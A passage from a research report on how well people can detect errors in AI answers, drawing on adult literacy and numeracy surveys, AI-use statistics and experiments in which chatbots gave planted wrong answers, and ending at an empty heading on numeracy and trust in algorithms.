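These estimates describe adults in general, but only some adults use AI, and those who do have more schooling on average. *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, reports that 33% of people aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI in the three months before the 2025 survey. The share was 49% among people with a high level of education, 26% among those with a medium level and 22% among those with a low level.

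Age makes an even larger difference. In the EU, 64% of people aged 16 to 24 had used generative AI, compared with 7% of those aged 65 to 74. In the United States, *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. Use also rises with income, from 41% of lower-income adults to 66% of higher-income adults. It hardly differs between men and women or among white, Black and Hispanic Americans.

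Euronews (2026) reports that highly educated people use AI tools most in every EU country it looked at except Ireland, where people with little education use them most. Students are the most frequent users in all 25 countries, and many of them count as having a low or medium level of education because they have not finished their studies.

Distrust of AI also keeps some of the people most likely to suspect an error from using chatbots. *Pew finds privacy and accuracy concerns keep many adults off AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 51% of adults never use a chatbot, and that 45% of these non-users name doubts about accuracy as a major reason. The figures come from Pew's October analysis of the February 2026 interviews used in *Americans and AI 2026*.

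### Why surveys disagree about the number of users

Surveys put the share of people who use AI anywhere from a third to more than half. The main reason is that they ask about different things:

| Survey | What people said they did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Eurostat, EU, 2025 | Used generative AI tools in the past three months | 33% |
| Pew, United States, February 2026 | Use chatbots at all | 49% |
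| SSRS, United States, February 2026 | Use AI platforms weekly | 52% |
| Brookings, United States, 2025 | Have used generative AI for personal purposes | 57% |
| Pew, United States, February 2026 | Read AI summaries in search results | 60% |

Digital Applied (2026), a guide for marketers, cites the figures from the polling firm SSRS and from Brookings, a think tank.

The wording of Eurostat's question probably lowers its result. According to Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools* (2026), Eurostat asked whether people had used such tools "to create content like text, images, programming code, or videos". Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a tax form may not consider that creating content. Eurostat also ran its survey a year before Pew's, while use was growing quickly.

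The two American surveys from February 2026 are harder to reconcile. One found more people using AI every week than the other found using chatbots at all, although SSRS also did the interviewing for Pew. The term "AI platforms" may well have made respondents think of more products than "chatbots" did, including search engines and image generators.

Comparisons over time have a similar problem, because Pew changed its question in 2026. Before then, it asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up could have answered yes to the old question but no to the new one.

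Weak readers may also be missing from some of these surveys. Of the 5,119 people in Pew's sample, 4,930 answered online, where they had to read the questions. The response rate was 3% after accounting for people who declined to join the panel or later left it. Pew weights its results by education, but this cannot fully correct for poor readers who avoid written surveys, because people with the same schooling differ a good deal in how well they read.

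The 60% who read AI summaries in search results may be the most useful figure for estimating how many people could check an AI answer. At least 11% of American adults read these summaries without using chatbots, and these people never decided to use AI. Readers of search summaries probably resemble the general population more closely than chatbot users do.

### From adults to users

One can estimate how well AI users read by combining Eurostat's figures on AI use with literacy results by education. The OECD's *PIAAC. Proficiency in key information-processing skills among adults* reports that 60% of 25-to-64-year-olds with tertiary education are at literacy Level 3 or higher, compared with 12% of those who did not finish upper secondary school and 42% of the whole age group.

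The calculation also needs the share of adults with each level of education, which the table assumes to be 40%, 45% and 15%. This split roughly reproduces both the overall literacy results and Eurostat's overall rate of use. The total comes to 42% if 36% of the middle group are at Level 3 or higher.

| Education | Share of adults (assumed) | Used generative AI | Share of AI users | At literacy Level 3 or higher |
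|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tertiary | 40% | 49% | 57% | 60% |
| Upper secondary | 45% | 26% | 34% | 36% |
| Below upper secondary | 15% | 22% | 10% | 12% |

Weighting the last column by each group's share of adults gives 42% at Level 3 or above, and weighting it by each group's share of AI users gives 47%. So users read somewhat better than adults in general, but more than half are still below Level 3. A rather different split of users, 30%, 50% and 20%, also gives 47%. Even if every user had a degree, 40% would be below Level 3.

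Similarly, the share of people at or below Level 1 falls from about 28% of adults to 23% of users. With these shares, the expected success rate on a Level 3 reading task is 47% for adults and about 50% for users, and on a Level 4 task it is 18% and about 20%. The difference between adults and users is much smaller than the one between England and Finland.

Users may read a little better than this. The calculation assumes that within each educational group, users read as well as non-users, but users are younger, and younger adults score higher. Eurostat's group with little education also includes teenagers who are still at school, many of whom will read better than a 50-year-old who left at 15. The OECD's results by education, which start at age 25, leave these teenagers out. These effects might add a few points, but age and education overlap, so one can't simply add the two gains together.

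In the United States, the adjustment for education should be smaller. In the Brookings data, 67% of adults with at least a bachelor's degree had used generative AI, compared with 57% of all adults. American graduates were about 1.2 times as likely as the average adult to use it, while highly educated Europeans were about 1.5 times as likely. As more people take up AI, its users will probably become more like the rest of the population, and the estimates for all adults will fit them better.

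In Pew's survey, 16% of adults said they use chatbots several times a day or more, and they must receive a large share of all answers. An estimate of how many answers are read by capable readers would have to give these heavy users more weight, but none of these surveys tested how well they read.

### How real checking differs from the test

The expected success rates describe people working on a test question. In several ways, checking an AI answer is harder.

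The question in Online Learning prompts people to compare the claims with the account, but readers of an AI summary may never begin to check. An estimate can account for this by multiplying the expected success rate by the share of people who try. If half of all readers compared a summary with its source, and half of those did so correctly, a quarter of all readers would have checked it properly.

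The test also puts both texts on the screen, whereas a chatbot user often has only the answer, and finding a source to check it against can be difficult. The Recycling Guide task, in which people only have to find the right page of a small website, is near the top of Level 2. The open web has far more pages, and many of them are wrong.

Some of the questions list possible answers. In Desk Cycling, the list narrows the search to a few statements, one of which is correct. A chatbot user has to consider every sentence in an answer that may contain no errors. This probably makes it harder to stay attentive, especially when the last 20 answers seemed fine.

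Everyday subjects also make the test easier. A visitor to a zoo knows what a queue is, but someone who asks a chatbot about a blood test may not know the words in the answer. Rouet and colleagues describe prior knowledge as a strong predictor of how well people understand and evaluate a text. Comparing sources also takes working memory, because readers must remember both the information and where it came from.

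Other differences make real checking easier. Rouet and colleagues also point out that knowing a subject well can make up for weak reading. A mechanic with a literacy score of 220 may immediately spot a wrong tyre pressure that an English teacher misses. Some errors, such as a kilo of salt in a recipe, are so crude that hardly anyone would miss them. People also don't need to check everything, and checking only the sentence a decision depends on makes the task shorter and perhaps a level easier.

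Outside a test, people can also get help. If two people of equal skill each do a Level 3 reading check, the chance that at least one gets it right averages 66%, compared with 47% for one person alone. If the second person is instead picked at random from the population, the chance is 72%. These figures assume that the two work separately and can then tell which of them is right. The woman with the benefit notice would do better to ask her sister to read the notice itself than to ask her whether the summary sounds right.

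Searching the web helps users check a simple fact, such as an opening time. To check a longer answer, they have to read more text and compare it with what the AI wrote. Search engines now often put an AI summary at the top of the results, so someone looking for a second opinion may get another AI answer that needs checking.

Checking a chatbot's answer is probably harder than the test for most people on most subjects they would ask about. It is therefore better to read the expected success rates as estimates of what people could do if they tried and had the source in front of them. However, the rates could easily be too low for someone who knows the subject well.

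### The missing questions at Level 5

The OECD left Level 5 questions out of the literacy test, mainly because they would take too long. They would have involved very long or complicated sets of documents, such as large catalogues or unsorted search results. About 1% of adults score at Level 5, but the OECD can only presume what they can do. Its description of Level 5 includes judging the reliability of unfamiliar sources and choosing information that is trustworthy as well as relevant.

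This is much of what a person has to do to check an AI answer about a medicine or a legal problem without a document to compare it with. The test therefore provides no direct evidence about one of the most important kinds of checking. If Level 5 reading tasks were 50 points harder than Level 4 ones, the method above would give an expected success rate of about 6%. This estimate extrapolates beyond any question the OECD has tried, and a person who already knows a good medical website could do far better.

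The numeracy test does reach Level 5. In its Flying Hours question (difficulty 496), people must choose the best type of graph to show how pilots' flying hours relate to their pay at ten airlines. Level 5 also includes judging whether a data set supports a claim. A chatbot can produce such a claim from an uploaded spreadsheet in seconds, and a user who confirms the arithmetic may still not notice that the data don't support the claim.

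## Experiments on noticing errors in AI answers

To test whether people notice errors without being prompted, researchers have given them an AI assistant without telling them that it makes mistakes. Most participants accepted most of the wrong answers. The experiments measured abilities other than reading and number skills, so it is less clear how much the results depend on those skills.

### Planted errors in reasoning questions

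In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave report three experiments with 1,372 people. Each person answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind easily. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

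Each question appeared next to a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. People could consult it as much as they liked before typing their own answer. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong answer to each question, always with a short explanation.

For the first experiment, 359 people came to a university laboratory, and about a third of them worked without the chatbot.

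| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot gave the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot gave the wrong answer | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on a little over half of the questions. When they did, they accepted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

The 80% figure overstates how gullible people were. The planted errors were mistakes that people tend to make anyway, and those without a chatbot got 54% of the questions wrong. Many of those who accepted a wrong answer would probably have given it by themselves. The drop in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5% is a fairer measure of the harm. People with a wrong chatbot got about 30% fewer questions right than they would have alone, although they didn't consult it on almost half of the questions.

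People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, rating their confidence at 77 on a 100-point scale, compared with 65 for those without it. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

Shaw and Nave then tested the effect of time pressure on 485 people, giving about half of them only 30 seconds per question. Everyone could use the chatbot on all questions but one. The table shows the share of correct answers on the question without the chatbot, and the share among the 315 people who consulted the chatbot at least twice.

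| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Question without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Regular users, chatbot right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Regular users, chatbot wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

When the chatbot was correct, regular users in a hurry did far better than people who had unlimited time but no chatbot. The hurried users got only about one question in eight right when the chatbot was wrong. Across all three experiments combined, time pressure lowered the share of wrong answers that people corrected to 6%, a drop of about 12 percentage points.

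The last experiment had 450 online participants. About half of them earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and they learned after every question whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without pay or feedback. They also rejected slightly fewer of its right answers (8% compared with 12%), so they had not just become more suspicious of every answer.

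Even so, they accepted more than half of the wrong answers. They got 46% of the questions right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64% without a chatbot. Everyone who received pay also received feedback, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped. Feedback would be harder to provide in everyday life, where people often find out much later, or never, that an answer was wrong.

Across all three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they accepted it 73% of the time, corrected it 20% of the time, and replaced it with a wrong answer of their own 7% of the time.

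### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Someone who can't check an answer can still decide not to rely on it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro studied this in five experiments with 3,132 people (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 2026). They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Online texts rarely mention such details, and the AI model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all of them wrong. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

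The table shows how often people declined to answer when they received no money for being right.

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Live AI answers on request | 36% | 6% |
| Stored AI answers on request | 44% | 3% |
| Stored answers, people also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% |
| Stored answers, no confidence ratings | 32% | 2% |
| AI answer appeared automatically | 35% | 1% |

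The last experiment most resembles using a search engine that puts an AI summary above the results. In it, people who hadn't asked for the AI's answer became just as unwilling to admit that they didn't know.

People with AI also gave fewer correct answers. In the unpaid groups, they got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without AI. AI access therefore did more than encourage people to guess at questions they would otherwise have left blank. Some must have accepted the AI's wrong answer when they already had the right one or could have worked it out. Yet people with AI had an average confidence of 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without it.

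In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. These incentives made them ask the AI less often when they had the choice, and they got more questions right. But they still rarely declined to answer. In the experiment that reminded participants of the payment before every question, people with AI got 16% right and declined 8%. At those rates, they would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for people without AI.

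Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible reliance on a good tool, because the tool was almost always wrong. But the participants didn't know that. When the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest one but often got the others right, so someone used to such models had some reason to trust the answer. Nobody has yet tested whether people would be as quick to stop answering "I don't know" with an AI that is usually right. If they were, it would do much less harm.

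### The effect of wording and length

People might still recognise a doubtful answer by the way it reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 native English speakers in the United States. Participants read an AI's answer and explanation, then estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. Some questions were multiple-choice, ranging from school to professional level, and the others were trivia. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, which got between 50% and 63% of the selected questions right.

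Given one right and one wrong answer, people rated the right one higher about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which users normally don't see, identified the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. People greatly overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the explanations. Some were long (typically 64 to 115 words), some were short (24 to 34 words), and some were a single sentence with no reasons. People trusted longer explanations more, but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated the right answer higher 54% of the time with long explanations, compared with 57% with the single sentence.

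People trusted answers less when they opened with wording such as "I am not sure" and more when they opened with "I am sure". Such wording is useful only if it matches the model's real chance of being right. To see what would happen if it did, the researchers kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to fit the model's internal probability. In this subset, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

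However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Participants followed the AI in 82% of cases. When they changed its answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the AI's original answers to those questions. They could sometimes tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to replace it with a better one. The experiment was designed to measure what people can tell from the answer alone, whereas in everyday life they could have looked for a source.

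These models are old, and current ones would get far more of the questions right. But the finding about length probably still matters, because chatbots now explain their wrong answers at least as fluently as they did then.

### Whether skill predicts who notices

Shaw and Nave also gave their participants a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and a questionnaire on need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking hard. In the combined data, people who scored lower on either measure or trusted AI more were more likely to accept a wrong answer instead of correcting it.

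Fluid intelligence had a large effect. On average, people accepted about 79% of the wrong answers that they either accepted or corrected. A score one standard deviation higher, roughly the distance from the average person to the top sixth, cut the odds of accepting by 63%. Taken at face value, this would mean that people one standard deviation above average accept about 58% of such answers, and people one standard deviation below accept about 91%.

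Results from the separate experiments are less consistent. In the experiment on time pressure, neither fluid intelligence nor need for cognition predicted who followed the chatbot's advice, but trust in AI strongly predicted it. People who used the chatbot regularly also scored about the same on the fluid intelligence test as those who hardly used it.

Good reasoners may also have rejected wrong answers because they had solved the problem themselves. This would work for the bat-and-ball problem, but not for a question about a medicine they have never heard of.

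Motivation also matters. Pay and feedback doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected, and they can hardly have improved anyone's arithmetic much in a few minutes. Many people who accept a wrong answer could therefore have caught it if they had tried harder.

#### Education and false headlines

Many surveys of AI users record education instead of skills, but in research on false news, education looks like a poor guide to how well people spot falsehoods. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) combined the raw data from 31 American experiments, in which 11,561 people judged whether news headlines were true and were right 68% of the time. More educated people were not clearly better at telling true headlines from false ones, but they were slightly more inclined to call any headline true.

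Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, the source of Shaw and Nave's questions, predicted how well people told true from false much better than education did. The effect was 0.66 on the scale of the analysis, compared with 0.07 for education. Older people also did better than younger ones, although older adults score lower in the Survey of Adult Skills. Their knowledge of the world may have made up for weaker reading.

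However, a headline takes little reading, and the samples probably included few people who would struggle with one. Comparing a summary with a two-page benefit notice takes much more reading, so education could well make a larger difference in that task.

#### Truth Quest and literacy by country

*The OECD Truth Quest Survey* (2024) compares 21 countries on a similar task. In a simulated social media feed, 40,765 adults each marked 28 claims about health, the environment and international affairs as true or false. The average score was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. People who felt confident that they could recognise false content scored 61%, and those who did not scored 60%.

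Some of the results match the literacy scores. Finland had the highest average literacy score in the Survey of Adult Skills and also the highest Truth Quest score, at 66%. Japan averaged 289 in literacy and scored about 62% on Truth Quest, while France averaged 255 and scored just above 55%. Brazil had the lowest Truth Quest score, at 54%, but it has never taken part in the Survey of Adult Skills.

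Yet the best and worst countries were only 12 percentage points apart, and other differences between countries could explain the gap. Swissinfo's *Swiss found to be gullible regarding fake news* notes that many people get their news from social media in Brazil (51%) and in Colombia (61%), which came second to last. But social media use doesn't explain Switzerland's poor result, since only 37% of people there get their news that way.

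The ranking also changes for AI-written text alone. Truth Quest included 12 claims that the OECD had generated with GPT-4. Brazilians and Colombians were among the best at recognising the true ones, and Finns were among the worst. This may be because Brazilians tended to call claims true and Finns tended to call them false, whoever had written them. A country's literacy score is therefore a poor guide to how well its people would judge a particular set of AI answers.

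People judged the AI-written claims correctly 68% of the time, more often than the human-written ones. But this is weak evidence that people find errors in AI text easier to spot, because it rests on 12 claims from a model released in 2023. The OECD also suggests that ChatGPT's safeguards may have kept it from producing more convincing falsehoods.

Participants could open more context before judging a claim, though it did not always help them. According to the OECD's *Spotlight. Media consumption and privacy* (2024), they opened it 29% of the time, with rates ranging from 21% in France and Brazil to 39% in Japan and the United Kingdom.

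#### Knowledge of AI and the missing reading test

Knowing more about AI may not protect people from overconfidence when they use it. Researchers at Aalto University in Finland reported in 2026 that people who knew more about AI overestimated how well they had done with it by a larger margin. A person can know that chatbots make mistakes and still believe they would have noticed one.

Shaw and Nave, Sultan and colleagues, and the Truth Quest survey measured fluid intelligence, performance on the Cognitive Reflection Test or education, rather than literacy or numeracy. The Cognitive Reflection Test is probably the closest to a numeracy test because its questions often require a small calculation, but it also measures whether people stop to doubt their first answer.

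Good reasoners tend to be good readers, so people with higher literacy probably accept somewhat fewer wrong answers. But these studies can't show how many fewer, or how someone at Level 2 would compare with someone at Level 4. They also give little reason to expect good readers to catch most errors when nothing prompts them to look.

### When accepting the AI's answer is reasonable

Shaw and Nave note that accepting an answer without checking it can be sensible if the AI is right more often than the user. In their first experiment, when the chatbot was right on half of the questions, people with access to it got about 51% right overall, compared with 46% for people without it. At the rates they found, access would have improved people's scores as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time.

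The argument is much stronger for an accurate AI. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and a user sometimes overrides it. Overriding a wrong answer gains at most one correct answer, while overriding a right answer loses one. The user therefore comes out ahead only if

5% × share of wrong answers rejected > 95% × share of right answers rejected.

At an accuracy of 95%, the user has to be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one (95/5 = 19). The ratio would have to be above 4 at 80% accuracy and above 99 at 99%.

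Nobody in Shaw and Nave's experiments came close to 19. The table shows the rejection rates for questions on which people consulted the chatbot. The last column shows the AI accuracy above which overriding the chatbot at these rates would do more harm than good.

| Group | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Ratio | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% | 2.8 | 73% |
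| Second experiment, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 1.3 | 56% |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds | 27.7% | 32.6% | 0.8 | 46% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 1.6 | 62% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 5.4 | 84% |

With an AI that is right on 950 of 1,000 questions, people who behaved as in the first experiment would correct at most 10 errors and spoil 69 right answers, so their accuracy would fall from 95% to 89%. The real result could be worse, because people who reject a wrong answer don't always find the right one. In the combined data they found it about 73% of the time, which raises the required ratio from 19 to about 26. But people would probably override the AI less often if it were nearly always right.

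So telling people to trust their own judgement more could easily make their answers worse. However, the calculation assumes that they replace the AI's answer with whatever they think is right. Someone who compares the answer with a source has better evidence and will rarely reject a correct one. If she catches 47% of the errors, the expected success rate on a Level 3 reading task, she does better than she would by accepting every answer, as long as she rejects fewer than about 2.5% of the correct ones. Many careful readers could probably manage that with the source in front of them.

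An average accuracy of 95% can also hide large differences between questions. The AI might be right 99% of the time on nine-tenths of the questions people ask and only 59% of the time on the rest. On the hard questions, a user would need a ratio of only about 1.4, which people exceeded in most of the groups above. Users could then accept answers to the easy questions and doubt answers to the hard ones, but only if they knew which were which. Steyvers and colleagues found that people can barely tell from the answers themselves.

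Finally, the calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. If the woman with the benefit notice doubts a correct summary, she wastes a phone call to the benefits office. If she accepts the summary that turned an "and" into an "or", she could lose her housing benefit. If the second mistake is 20 times as bad for her as the first, the required ratio falls from 19 to just under 1, and she should ring the office about every summary, even if she can't tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

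## Experiments on checking numbers, risks and charts

A wrong figure is often harder to notice than a wrong sentence. If a chatbot calls a medicine safe in one paragraph and dangerous in the next, a careful reader can see the contradiction without knowing any medicine. But the wrong 12% in the summary of the housing benefit notice reads as smoothly as the correct 15%, so a reader needs a rough idea of how large the figure should be, or has to redo the calculation, to catch the error.

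A rough estimate will expose a misplaced decimal point but not an error as small as this one. Some figures are correct but still misleading. To recognize these, people need to know the base rate, which is how common something was to begin with.

### A drug that "cuts risk by 50%"

Suppose a man asks a chatbot about a drug and reads that it "cuts the risk of a stroke by 50%". In the trial behind the claim, 2 in 1,000 people had a stroke without the drug and 1 in 1,000 had one with it. The 50% is the relative risk reduction, the fall in risk as a share of the starting risk:

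(2 − 1) / 2 = 50%

The absolute risk reduction is 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 percentage points, so about 1,000 people would have to take the drug for one to avoid a stroke. *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool* explains that the relative reduction is 50% whether a risk falls from 10% to 5% or from 2% to 1%. The man therefore can't tell from the relative reduction how much he stands to gain.

If the answer gave both counts, a reader at Level 1 in numeracy could probably see that one stroke is fewer than two. Given only the 50%, the same reader might well conclude that the drug saves half of the people who take it. A reader at Level 2 can halve a number but also has to think to ask what the 50% is a percentage of, which a reader at Level 4 is more likely to do.

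The table gives rough chances of success for people in the middle of each level, based on success rates from the OECD's numeracy test. The test has no question like this one, so the difficulty of each task is a guess.

| What the answer gives | What the reader has to do | Assumed difficulty | Level 1 reader | Level 2 reader | Level 4 reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 50% and the starting risk | Work out that 1 person in 1,000 benefits | Level 2 | 26% | 68% | 99% |
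| Only the 50% | Notice that the starting risk is missing, find it and do the calculation | Level 4 | 10% | 23% | 66% |

The first row is probably too optimistic. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that gave patients both the starting risk and the relative reduction. Only 28% correctly identified the absolute benefit. That is close to the expected success rate of all adults on a Level 4 numeracy task (32%) and far below their expected rate on a Level 2 task (68%).

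### How people read risk figures

Studies of risk often measure numeracy with a test of only 3 to 11 questions. *The Lure of Beauty* gives the example of asking how many of 1,000 people would get a disease if the chance is 10%. In *Impact of numeracy on understanding of prostate cancer risk reduction*, Koo, Brackett and colleagues (2017) asked 200 men at an American clinic three questions, and most of the men got at least one wrong.

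Respondents in *Health numeracy in Japan* got nearly 90% of such questions right, which fits Japan's high numeracy score in the Survey of Adult Skills. But nearly 30% failed to convert a percentage with a decimal into a number of people. The man with the drug would have to make this conversion to understand a risk of 0.1%.

#### Relative and absolute risks

Farmer and colleagues tested the two ways of stating a risk on readers of the BBC's website. In March 2019 the site ran a story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment, a slight decline in memory and thinking. Some readers saw that eating mushrooms lowered the risk by 50%, and others that it lowered the risk from 19 in 100 to 9 in 100. A survey at the end of the story drew 1,093 usable responses, about 80% of them from people with a degree.

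Readers who had seen only the 50% figure had to guess the two risks. Their median guesses, 17 and 9 in 100, were very close to the truth, but individual guesses were often far off, which matters for someone reading an AI answer alone. The median error was 11 points for the higher risk and 6 for the lower one, compared with zero for both among people who had seen the actual risks.

Readers of the 50% version also found the story as easy to understand as other readers did. They apparently didn't feel that anything was missing, so they had little reason to look for the starting risk.

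The wording can also change decisions. Farmer and colleagues cite a study in which 57% of patients would choose a medicine when they read its relative benefit, compared with 15% when they read its absolute benefit. Doctors are affected too. In another study they cite, 94% of doctors called a drug effective when they saw the relative reduction in deaths, compared with 68% of those who saw the same result as a reduction of two percentage points.

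#### Percentages and natural frequencies

People find it even harder to work out what a positive medical test means. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 80% of those who have it but gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. Many people would assume a positive result means they probably have the disease.

The calculation is easier with natural frequencies, which are counts of people. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, 99 also test positive. So 8 of the 107 people who test positive, or about 7%, have the disease.

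Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis in which 4% of people solved Bayesian reasoning problems stated in probabilities and 24% solved them when stated in natural frequencies. In their own study, many of those who failed had converted the frequencies back into probabilities. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, almost nobody was correct when the results came as percentages, compared with almost 30% when they came as frequencies. People rated both versions about equally useful.

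A chatbot that gives counts would therefore make its answers much easier to check, but about three-quarters of people would still get this kind of problem wrong.

### Ratios and political data

People also go wrong when they compare groups of different sizes. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives a fictional example about gun control:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share in which crime rose |
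|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

In these data, crime rose less often in cities with gun control. Many people compare only 223 with 107 and conclude the opposite. An AI summary could make the same mistake, and a reader who checked it against the table would find both numbers there.

In a well-known experiment published in 2017, Dan Kahan and colleagues showed participants a table of this kind, presented to some as a study of gun control and to others as a study of a skin cream. More numerate people read the skin cream table more accurately, but they read the gun control table more accurately only when the result suited their politics. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their skill with numbers to defend their political side. If so, better numeracy would help little in checking AI answers on divisive subjects.

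Later studies mostly failed to find this. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one independent replication (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results. One of the failures, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans, 1,114 people in all, in how well they read data on topics such as masks and vaccines.

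Kahan and a co-author had blamed the failures on small, unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a nationally representative panel of 2,355 Americans, about twice the size of the original sample. One of the original researchers had agreed beforehand that the panel was suitable. They tested gun control and four other divisive topics.

People were about 9 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the result suited their politics. More numerate people did better, and their advantage was almost exactly the same whether or not the result suited them. Numeracy thus seems to help equally with welcome and unwelcome figures, although political bias remains.

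### Misleading charts

A chart can mislead even when every number in it is correct. The best-known trick is to cut off the vertical axis so that a small rise looks steep. In *Misleading graphs in context*, Driessen, Vos and colleagues (2022) showed 247 American adults a line graph in which the population of an invented bird in Denmark grew by about 16%. On average, people estimated the growth at 19% when the graph had a full axis and 29% when the axis was cut off.

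People's opinions changed much less. The cut-off axis moved their judgement of the situation by 0.25 points on a five-point scale from very bad to very good. Changing the accompanying story to describe the bird as a pest instead of endangered moved it by 1.86 points.

Driessen and colleagues seem too optimistic in concluding that misleading graphs do less harm than experts feared. They relied partly on the finding that the effect on the estimates was no longer significant once they took graph-reading skill into account. But their model lets the effect vary with skill, so they tested only the effect for a person who scored zero on the graph-reading test. In the same model, the effect is still about nine percentage points for a person with an average score.

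*ChartAttack* (2026) used AI models to generate misleading charts without changing the data, for example by inverting an axis. People answered questions about the data significantly less accurately when they saw these charts. Comparing the numbers with the source would not reveal the problem, because they match, so readers have to look at the axes.

People seem able to learn to resist misleading graphs. In *Debunking misleading graphs effectively*, Wijnker, Burger and colleagues (2026) showed corrected versions of misleading graphs to 130 young people in or just out of vocational education in the Netherlands. The corrections reduced the misleading effect, and afterwards new graphs with the same flaws misled participants less.

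### AI tutors that make mistakes

Most of the research on risks and charts involved no AI. The closest experiments on AI errors with numbers come from education. Like many other chatbot users, learners ask about things they don't yet understand.

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot for introductory statistics and planted factual errors in its answers. The 177 participants, college students and other adults, had an online textbook and could search the web. They could report problems using a button under each answer, and earned a small bonus for doing so.

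People using a chatbot that made errors had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). They got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for people whose chatbot made no errors. The study was quasi-experimental, so other differences between the groups may explain part of this gap.

These learners corrected wrong answers about as rarely as people did in Shaw and Nave's reasoning puzzles, even though the learners had sources to check against and knew to look for problems. Many checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already believed. This works for someone who knows the subject, but a beginner has few beliefs about it, so a wrong formula is unlikely to conflict with any of them.

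The errors did more harm to learners who knew less statistics and to women. Non-native English speakers and people who had used chatbots less were less likely to report errors. The result for non-native speakers suggests that language can limit how well people check statistics, though the study did not measure literacy or numeracy separately.

A tutor that is always wrong may do less damage than one that is wrong half the time. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) had 252 learners work on 12 mathematics problems. One group received feedback that was always correct, another feedback that was wrong half the time, a third feedback that was always wrong, and a fourth no feedback. Learners whose feedback was always correct or always wrong improved significantly more than those who received none. Steinbach and colleagues do not report such a gain for the group whose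 feedback was wrong half the time.

Learners who received entirely wrong feedback may have noticed the errors, spent more time on them and thought harder. Those who knew more mathematics at the start were better at recognising wrong feedback. But learners can soon tell that a tutor is unreliable if it is wrong every time. Real AI systems are usually right, so their users have much less reason to become suspicious.

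Warning people that an AI can make mistakes may change what they do without making them better at the task. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) studied 252 pupils at a Tokyo school and told some of them that their algebra tutoring software could make mistakes. These pupils asked for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others, but made about as many errors. The software never made a mistake, so the experiment can't show whether the warning would have helped pupils catch one.

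Li, Song and colleagues (2026) followed up the statistics experiment in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* and found that shorter answers helped people detect errors of logic. A chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led people to adopt fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed.

### Numeracy and trust in algorithms

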